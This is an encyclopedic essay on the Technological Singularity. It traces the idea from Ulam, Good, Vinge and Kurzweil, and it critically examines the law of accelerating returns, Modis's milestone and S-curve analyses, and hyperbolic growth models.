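# The Technological Singularity: accelerating progress, the limit of human understanding, and the contrast with the Fourth Industrial Revolution

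## What the Technological Singularity is and where the idea came from

The Technological Singularity, or simply the Singularity, is a supposed point or period at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for unaided humans to follow or foresee. In the usual version of the claim, technology has long been improving at an accelerating pace, and the pace will jump once something more intelligent than a human takes over invention. This might be a computer program, a network of computers, or a person with a machine-enhanced brain. Ordinary people would then be unable to keep up with new inventions, and earlier forecasts would be of little use. Writers disagree about whether "Singularity" should refer to the acceleration, the superhuman intelligence, or the failure of foresight.

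### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value is undefined or grows without limit. A simple example is 1/x, which is 10 when x is 0.1, 1,000 when x is 0.001, and undefined when x is zero. In physics, the word refers to the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give matter an infinite density. The event horizon is a boundary around that centre from which no light can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside it.

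The metaphor combines a mathematical idea, a curve that climbs so steeply that at some date it has no finite value, with a physical one, a barrier that we cannot see past. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to establish the term, emphasized the barrier. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down and need not involve anything infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, likewise traces the metaphor to black holes and compares the arrival of superhuman intelligence to crossing an event horizon.

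The singularity metaphor invites the easy objection that nothing in the real world becomes infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, regrets that this reasoning has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He collects nine meanings of the term from the literature. Only one involves an infinite rate of progress, and he finds few people, if any, who think that one is plausible.

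### Four founding statements

The earliest text on the singularity that later writers regularly cite is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, had died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. Ulam writes that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

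People have relied heavily on that one sentence, though it mentions neither intelligent machines nor a particular growth curve. The wording is Ulam's. He quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before it, on von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science, but the sentence about the singularity has no quotation marks, and it is unclear which of the two men came up with the word. Ulam was also short of time, and in a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer he described his first draft as "written in haste". Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite, but Ulam does not explain in the obituary whether he meant anything so exact. The sentence is good evidence that the two men discussed accelerating technology as a possible break in history, but it does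 little to show that von Neumann had a theory of it.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations sometimes omit. The paper's summary includes the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good also declined to guess what principles the later,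 machine-designed machines would use, an early hint of the problem of foresight.

Vinge connected Good's machine with the word "singularity". By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science and science-fiction magazine. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, by Vinge, lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, reproduced in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then go through a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He drew some of his evidence from his own work as a science-fiction writer, arguing that writers could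 no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war to hold progress back.

Ten years later he gave the idea its standard form in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, any of which would be enough: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the brain. He calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and does not accept that there could be one without it. He reads von Neumann as still thinking of "normal progress", which alone would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.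 If the Singularity failed to happen, Vinge writes, computer hardware would become very powerful and then stop improving because people could not automate the ever more complex work of designing it, though the result might well look like a golden age. He also disagrees with Good about control, because he does not believe that such an intelligent machine would remain anyone's tool.

The best-known version of the idea is by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge describes an event that might take people by surprise, while Kurzweil describes a stretch of years at the steep end of a long exponential trend and stresses that growth rates stay finite during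 it. A larger difference is that Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and become far more intelligent themselves, so history would appear to break only from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity". He also reads his own theory into Ulam's sentence, presenting it as von Neumann's observation that progress is exponential, although the obituary contains no such observation.

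By 2005, "singularity" could mean either machines overtaking humans or humans merging with machines. Eden treats these as separate scenarios, the first usually seen as a threat and the second as a promise, and blames the shared name for much of the confusion in public debate.

### Nine meanings and three groups

Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the meanings of "technological singularity" in use and listed some names associated with each. "Superintelligence" generally means an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in practically every intellectual task, though his entry under that name requires only minds smarter than human ones.

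| Meaning | What it asserts | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
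| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
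| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the Singularity is the midpoint where it begins to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Some of these contradict each other. For Modis, the Singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil means. Others overlap, and Sandberg notes that Vinge's 1993 paper uses several at once. Sandberg reduces the list to three main groups: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and the prediction horizon.

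The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn much the same division in 1998, in a symposium published as *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He called the parts Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He asked Vinge to suppose that progress turns nearly vertical and superintelligence arrives, but people can still predict a fair amount about what follows. Would that mean there was no Singularity, or that Vinge had misjudged its nature? Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but one worth settling before an argument starts.

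Definitions of the singularity vary. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses one from *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012). It has three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. By 2016 Eden had settled on the formula "acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence", explaining that the earlier version left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. His "discontinuity" covers both a turning point in history and the inability to see past it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden reports, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity.

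The early internet shows how progress can accelerate without becoming incomprehensible. In the mid-1980s it had only tens of thousands of nodes, and engineers were adding a few thousand a year. But the total was doubling every year, and ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. As Kurzweil points out, anyone who knew the doubling time could have worked out that there would be tens of millions of nodes ten years later. What people would do with those nodes was much harder to guess. Superintelligence can also arise without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year, yet still passes through the narrow range of human ability and exceeds it.

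### Three growth curves

Much of the argument over the Singularity depends on which kind of growth is meant, and everyday language doesn't distinguish between them. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage in each unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like exponential growth, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling.

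The table shows three hypothetical quantities that all start at 1. The exponential one doubles every ten years. The hyperbolic one grows by about 1 per cent a year at first, 2 per cent a year by year 50 and 10 per cent a year by year 90. The S-curve begins at nearly the same pace as the exponential but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
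| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 80 | 256 | 5 | 72 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 91 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |

The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three for most of the century, then overtakes the other two in the final year. The exponential quantity has no such special date, because it grows by the same percentage every year. For this reason, Thorstad separates two senses of "accelerating". Growth can accelerate in absolute terms, with each year adding more than the last, or its percentage rate can rise. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense, and it can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which accelerates in both senses.

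Sceptics usually propose an S-curve instead, in which growth eventually levels off. In one of Kurzweil's own illustrations, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. Kurzweil tells the story to show how exponential growth catches people out, but it also supports the sceptics, because the pads have to stop spreading when they reach the shore. Sandberg accepts that anything dependent on physical resources must slow down eventually, even for a civilisation that spreads through space, but doubts that knowledge has so clear a limit.

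In its early stages, an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. At year 20 in the table, the S-curve is at 3.9 and the exponential is at 4, a difference too small to detect in most real measurements. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Exponential and even hyperbolic curves fitted that growth well, yet by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes from this case that a record of fast growth is not enough to show that the growth will last, and that anyone who projects it forward needs a separate argument.

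## Exponential progress and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his case for the Singularity on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, individual technologies improve quickly for a while and then level off, but new ones keep replacing them, so technological progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil proposed the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), added equations in a 2001 essay, and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His forecasts, including the date of 2045 for the Singularity, are largely extrapolations from this law.

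### How one technology leads to the next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) begins his argument with feedback, describing evolution as a process that uses the results of each stage to produce the next. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, which sped up the stages that followed. Similarly, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers designed new computers using existing ones. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more investment, which adds to the acceleration.

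Kurzweil accepts that no single method can improve for ever. Each "paradigm", his word for an approach to a problem, follows an S-curve. In *Celebrating*, a set of essays reissued for the anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) writes that as a method matures, pressure builds to replace it and research money flows towards a replacement, which is usually already in use in a small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors were well established in portable radios, and they replaced tubes in computers too. The new method then starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves continue the exponential growth.

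The last step needs more support than the others, because a chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if each new technology's ceiling is a constant multiple of the one before and the technologies arrive at regular intervals. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the chain grows tenfold per decade, which is exponential. If each ceiling is only ten units higher than the last, the chain grows linearly. If the intervals between technologies also lengthen, it grows more slowly still.

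Kurzweil expects this because innovators try to improve things by multiples, which makes innovation "multiplicative, not additive". He also argues that the process is unlikely to run out of resources, because it draws on its own growing stock of tools and the endless variety of its surroundings. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain it eventually, but not in this century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that he extends the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to intelligence that spreads through the universe. On that scale, they write, the law becomes a claim about the direction of history rather than a generalisation about computer hardware.

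### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model covers only computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW

And knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially:

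W = W₀e^(abt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows in the same way, and both double every 0.69/(ab) years. (Kurzweil's printed version leaves out the starting stock. Taken literally, it would begin with no knowledge and never acquire any.)

This model gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, but his data on computers curve upwards. He therefore adds a third quantity, N, the amount of money spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too: N = N₀e^(kt). New knowledge now depends on all the computing that people pay for, which is N times V:

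dW/dt = bNV = abN₀e^(kt)W

Write g for abN₀, the growth rate at the start. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is ge^(kt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives the logarithm of W/W₀, and so

W = W₀ exp[(g/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If knowledge initially grows by 10 per cent a year and spending grows by 5 per cent a year, the growth rate of knowledge reaches 20 per cent after about 14 years and 40 per cent after about 28.

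Kurzweil makes an algebraic error here. His final formula raises a constant to the power t twice, which is the same as raising it to the power t². This growth accelerates, but the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. The error matters little because he draws his graph from a separate double exponential formula fitted to the data.

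The assumptions matter more. Computing power (V) and knowledge (W) grow exponentially only if they are exactly proportional. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, because later discoveries helped less than earlier ones, then W would grow as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year. Kurzweil calls proportionality a conservative assumption because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but he has no independent measure of W to check it against. Sandberg questions the assumption that spending on computing follows a fixed timetable. If knowledge makes the economy richer, that spending should rise with knowledge. Any such feedback would make the equations behave much like those that reach infinity at a finite date, a result Kurzweil does not want.

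### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known figure derived from the law is Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

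The 2001 essay does not show the calculation, but its other figures suggest the first method. It predicts a century of progress in 25 calendar years. At closing rates, the first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and the next half-decade as another 40, for a total of 100, whereas continuous growth would give 67. The account of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, is also consistent with closing rates.

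| Period | Kurzweil's figure (years of progress) | Closing rates | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 years after 2000 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| First 90 years | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,370 |
| Whole 21st century | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,760 |
| Whole 20th century | 25, later 20 | 20 | 14 |

Kurzweil's figures are not fully consistent. The 2001 essay credits the twentieth century with about 25 years of progress, which fits neither method unless the doublings came more slowly in the early decades. One of the reissued essays changes the figure to 20. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expects another 20 years of progress in the 14 calendar years after 2000 and the same amount in the next seven, close to the 13 and 7 years that continuous growth gives. Counting at closing rates inflates the total by about 39 per cent, but this is a minor fault because either method gives the twenty-first century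 about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

The claim that progress doubles every ten years is hard to believe. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates that this implies growth of 7 per cent a year. If progress has always doubled every ten years, the post adds, people made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. Kurzweil could answer that doublings used to take longer, since he says that the acceleration is itself accelerating. But his estimate that the twentieth century's progress equals 20 years at the rate of 2000 requires ten-year doublings throughout the century. The 1990s would then account for half of the century's progress, while the decade from 1901 to 1910, which included the first aeroplane flight and Einstein's special relativity, would equal about a week of progress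 at the rate of 2000. Most people would take this as a sign that the calculation measures something other than progress.

### The record of computing

Kurzweil's strongest evidence is the falling price of calculation. For the 2001 essay, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines are of five types: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, or integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

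The chart supports an important part of the law, the claim that exponential progress can outlast any one technology. The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but Kurzweil's data show rapid improvement long before anyone had made one, and show it continuing through four changes of hardware. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and that nobody could name a device from 1901 with better value than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because anyone can look up speeds and prices.

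The second exponential, the rise in the growth rate, is much slower than the phrase "double exponential" suggests. Kurzweil's fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is 10 raised to the power 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. It implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate takes about 57 years to double. From 2000 onwards, he switches to counting the simpler operations of neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells. He takes these operations to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations, and estimates that the switch brings the later milestones forward by about six years.

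Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth type of hardware, perhaps three-dimensional circuits built from carbon nanotubes, to replace integrated circuits. In 2026 the leading AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits.

Kurzweil's chart shows how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys. The total computing power in use also rises when people spend more. A company that orders twice as many of the same chips doubles its computing power without any advance in technology. In his model, the total is N times V, where N is spending and V is the computing power bought per unit of money, so only V measures the improvement in the machines. The rapid construction of AI data centres is therefore weak evidence for the trend on his chart.

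### From computing power to progress

The law of accelerating returns is supposed to cover what people achieve with computing power as well as the power itself. Computing power is an input that people use to design drugs, predict the weather or watch films, so even a perfect exponential in computing would not show that the results improve exponentially.

The American historian Henry Adams made a similar leap in 1904. According to Fisher and Severini, he noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a reasonable measure of industry in 1904, but its growth was weak evidence of how thought would develop.

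An output can easily grow more slowly than its input. Sandberg mentions Rescher's law, according to which the number of first-rate scientific findings rises with the logarithm of the money invested. If that is right, and spending doubles every decade, each decade adds only the same number of first-rate findings as the one before, so findings grow linearly while spending grows exponentially. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil likewise said that the internet's value to him rises logarithmically with its number of users. He still had the total value growing faster than the number of users because he added up the benefit to every user, but adding users does not make each of them much better off.

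Slower progress in one area also limits the benefit of faster progress in another. Suppose that computing makes up a tenth of the cost of developing a medicine, and laboratory work and clinical trials make up the rest. If computing became free, developing the medicine would cost only a tenth less. Faster computers could reduce the cost further by changing how trials are run, but that would need separate evidence, because falling chip prices don't show it.

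Productivity, the value that workers produce per hour, offers a rough test of the law. In 2005 the economist Arnold Kling considered what Kurzweil's doubling would mean for it. A passage quoted in the discussion at Econlib (2005) starts from annual growth of 3.5 per cent in the decade to 2005, and arrives at 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. US productivity growth came nowhere near those rates. In the same discussion another economist, Barkley Rosser, explained why growth need not accelerate. The number of patents had been climbing for decades with little change in productivity growth, as one would expect if research brings diminishing returns. Productivity figures miss some benefits, such as free online services, but for the law to hold, the missing part would have to be several times as large as everything the statistics record.

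### Charts of turning points

Kurzweil measures progress as a whole by listing the great turning points of history and checking whether the gaps between them shrink. In an article for Scientific American, he writes that as order increases, "the time between salient events grows shorter". His 2005 book has several charts of these gaps, from billions of years ago to the computer age, and the points fall close to a straight line.

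Some of the data came from a critic, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2002). In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wanted to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. He defined the importance of a turning point as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the turning points on a list are equally important, the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the gap that follows it, so halving the gap doubles the complexity. Complexity measured this way depends only on the length of the gaps, and it will rise on any list whose entries get closer together towards the present.

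Modis collected 13 lists with a total of 302 dates from sources that included the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. To merge them, he sorted the dates into intervals that lengthen towards the past, each chosen to hold one cluster of dates. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, the latest being the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated together to about 1995. He then fitted two curves, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its calendar date.

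With the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is about 47 per cent as long as the one before. The next gaps would last 13.4, 6.3, 3 and 1.4 years, and after about 25 years milestones would arrive every few days. With the logistic curve, change was fastest around 1990 and has been slowing since, and the next three gaps would last 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted better and because he found the exponential forecast absurd. The symmetry of the logistic curve also had the odd implication that the universe would end in about 15 billion years.

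Modis's statistical tests gave a confidence level of 70 per cent for the logistic fit and 30 per cent for the exponential one, so neither curve could be ruled out. The logistic curve's advantage would still be substantial evidence if the margins of error were reliable, but they are least reliable where the two curves diverge. Among the other compilers, only Sagan had covered the twentieth century, and his dates were too coarse to help much, so Modis relied on his own list for that period. Because each of these recent milestones had only one source, he could not estimate their errors from disagreements between lists, and gave them the average error of the rest.

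Kurzweil used the same milestones in his 2005 book and read them as exponential growth. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, traced one of the charts back to Modis, found no identifiable source for another, and refitted the data that he could reconstruct. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones per year, and obtained this formula:

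rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The estimated rate of milestones rises from about one per thousand years in the year 29 to one per century in 1829. This is hyperbolic growth, and Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling it exponential. Exponential growth would form a straight line on a chart with one logarithmic axis, but these points need two logarithmic axes to form one.

The same milestones can fit an exponential curve when counted one by one and a hyperbolic curve when plotted against calendar time. If every gap is about half as long as the one before, the gaps add up to a finite total, and each takes up about half of the time that remains. The rate is then roughly two divided by the time remaining, which is Korotayev's formula. Modis's ratio of 47 per cent gives a numerator of 1.9, compared with Korotayev's 2.054. Kurzweil's claim is about calendar time, so "exponential" is the wrong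 word for it. The rate in the formula becomes infinite at a fixed date, but Korotayev thinks that date more probably marks a turning point after which change slows down. He does not expect the rate to rise much further.

He reports an almost perfect fit, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that the formula accounts for all the variation in the data. An invented example shows why this is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose one notable event has happened every ten years for 100,000 years, with no acceleration. A historian lists nine of these events. Recent events seem more distinct than remote ones, so the list includes two from the last hundred years, two from the several hundred years before that, two from the several thousand before that, and so on.

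| Listed event (years ago) | Gap to the next listed event (years) | Events left out of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 6,999 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 699 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 69 |
| 300 | 200 | 19 |
| 100 | 70 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | | |

Each gap is about 70 per cent of the time that separates the event from the present. On a chart with two logarithmic scales, the points form a nearly straight line (R² above 0.999), which implies that change is about to become infinitely fast. But the acceleration comes entirely from the historian's choices. A historian using the same method 500 years earlier would have found that change was about to become infinitely fast then.

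Modis merged his lists using intervals that lengthen towards the past, which could have a similar effect because such intervals tend to produce milestones that are more widely spaced further back. Using many lists does not remove the problem if all the compilers know more about recent times than about remote ones. Korotayev has examined this objection in terms of the Weber–Fechner law, a rule from psychology that people judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. In a later chapter, Korotayev accepts that the effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that real acceleration is the main reason for this one. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since few people would say that as much changed between 300,000 and 290,000 years ago as in the last 10,000 years. The charts can't show how much of it is real, because nobody has a rule for identifying milestones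 that works equally well for the Cambrian period and the 1990s.

### The dispute over S-curves

Modis became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics after a journal asked him to review the 2005 book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complains that followers of the singularity idea sounded unscientific, though he admits that the BBC science programme *Horizon* had found his own papers on the subject "too speculative".

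Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the equation for the S-curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth remaining before the ceiling. The second factor hardly changes while the ceiling is far away, so the curve looks exponential at first. When the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher, but by the halfway point it is twice as high.

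From this Modis tries to estimate how much growth remains. He argues that a trend begins to affect society seriously when it reaches between 7 and 13 per cent of its ceiling, so it can grow at most another 14-fold. By his reckoning, US oil production was at 7 per cent in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses for personal transport, and world population was at 8 per cent when it began to surge in the mid-nineteenth century. A 14-fold increase in computing power would be useful but would fall far short of a Singularity. The weakness of this method is that it requires knowing the ceiling. Modis could estimate the ceilings for oil and population because those curves had already begun to bend, but the percentage cannot be calculated for a trend that is still exponential, because its ceiling is unknown.

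Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more convincing. Kurzweil cited the close correlation between US economic data and an exponential curve as evidence that the economy was growing exponentially. Modis replies that a high correlation is a poor test, since two curves can correlate closely and still be far apart. When he measured the distance between the curve and the data, he found that an S-curve fitted about three times as well as an exponential curve. The same warning applies to the R² values of milestone charts.

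Kurzweil answers the general objection with the law of accelerating returns, under which each technology follows an S-curve but another then takes over. According to Modis, Kurzweil dismisses the final ceiling because it lies beyond the Singularity and so makes no practical difference. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The two therefore agree that each technology's growth is S-shaped and that all growth must end, but they disagree about when, and the logistic equation cannot settle that. Modis (2007) recalls a remark by Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took it as a tease and replied that proving a natural law takes a little more than that, but the remark is a fair warning about how easily the curve fits.

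Both sides have made forecasts that can now be checked. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none of them when he revisited the subject twenty years after his first paper, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. This counts against a literal reading of the milestone charts, although someone else might have included the smartphone or deep learning. His logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, years ahead of that forecast, and expects the next one around 2050.

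The estimated peak has also moved. The 2002 paper put the fastest change around 1990. The 2025 paper puts it "around our times", with the decline still to come, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again expects the slowdown to begin soon. One would expect this shift if the events on such lists always cluster near the year someone compiles them.

Modis's clearest forecasting error concerns the internet. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the boom years were over, when 68 per cent of Americans were online. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that US use had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, but it later passed 90 per cent. Smartphones probably explain part of the growth. If so, a new technology raised the ceiling of an old one, as Kurzweil describes. Internet use still had to follow something like an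 S-curve, because no more than 100 per cent of people can go online, and that limit kept the error small. Computing power per dollar has no such obvious maximum, so a ceiling estimated in the same way could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

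## Growth that runs to infinity by a fixed date

Exponential growth, however fast, never becomes infinite, and neither does Kurzweil's double exponential. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents of the Singularity argue only for exponential growth. Others have looked in records of population and economic output for hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity by a fixed date, and some have calculated that date. The most famous result was 13 November 2026.

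### One equation with three outcomes

Most of these models are versions of a single equation:

X′ = gX^φ

In the equation X′ = gX^φ, X is the quantity that grows, such as population or knowledge, and X′ is the amount it gains per year. The constant g sets the pace, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the size of X affects its growth. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as X grows, and growth is slower than exponential. If φ is exactly 1, the rate stays at g, which is exponential growth. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with X, and X becomes infinite at a finite date.

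Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so that growth begins at 2 per cent a year whatever the exponent. When φ is 1, X after t years is e^(gt). Otherwise it is

X = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When φ is 1.5, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly 100 years in total.

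The date is very sensitive to the exponent. With the same g, infinity is 50 years away if φ is 2, 500 if φ is 1.1, and 5,000 if φ is 1.01. Whenever φ is above 1, the current growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of (φ − 1) and the number of years left. If φ is 2, for example, growth of 5 per cent a year means that 20 years remain.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a fixed date. In a series of models that Sandberg reviews, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried equations for growth slightly faster than exponential. The equation X′ = (1 + ln X)X gives a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil, who discussed these models with Moravec and Vinge, thought an exponent above 1 for knowledge was hard to justify on theoretical grounds.

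Another difficulty is that intelligence has no natural unit. Walsh notes that whether it grows exponentially depends on the scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Changing to a logarithmic scale would not remove the date at which intelligence becomes infinite, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite, but it would change the exponent estimated from earlier data. Population and output have natural units, or nearly so, which is one reason most attempts to find φ in real data have used them.

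### Henry Adams and the square roots of history

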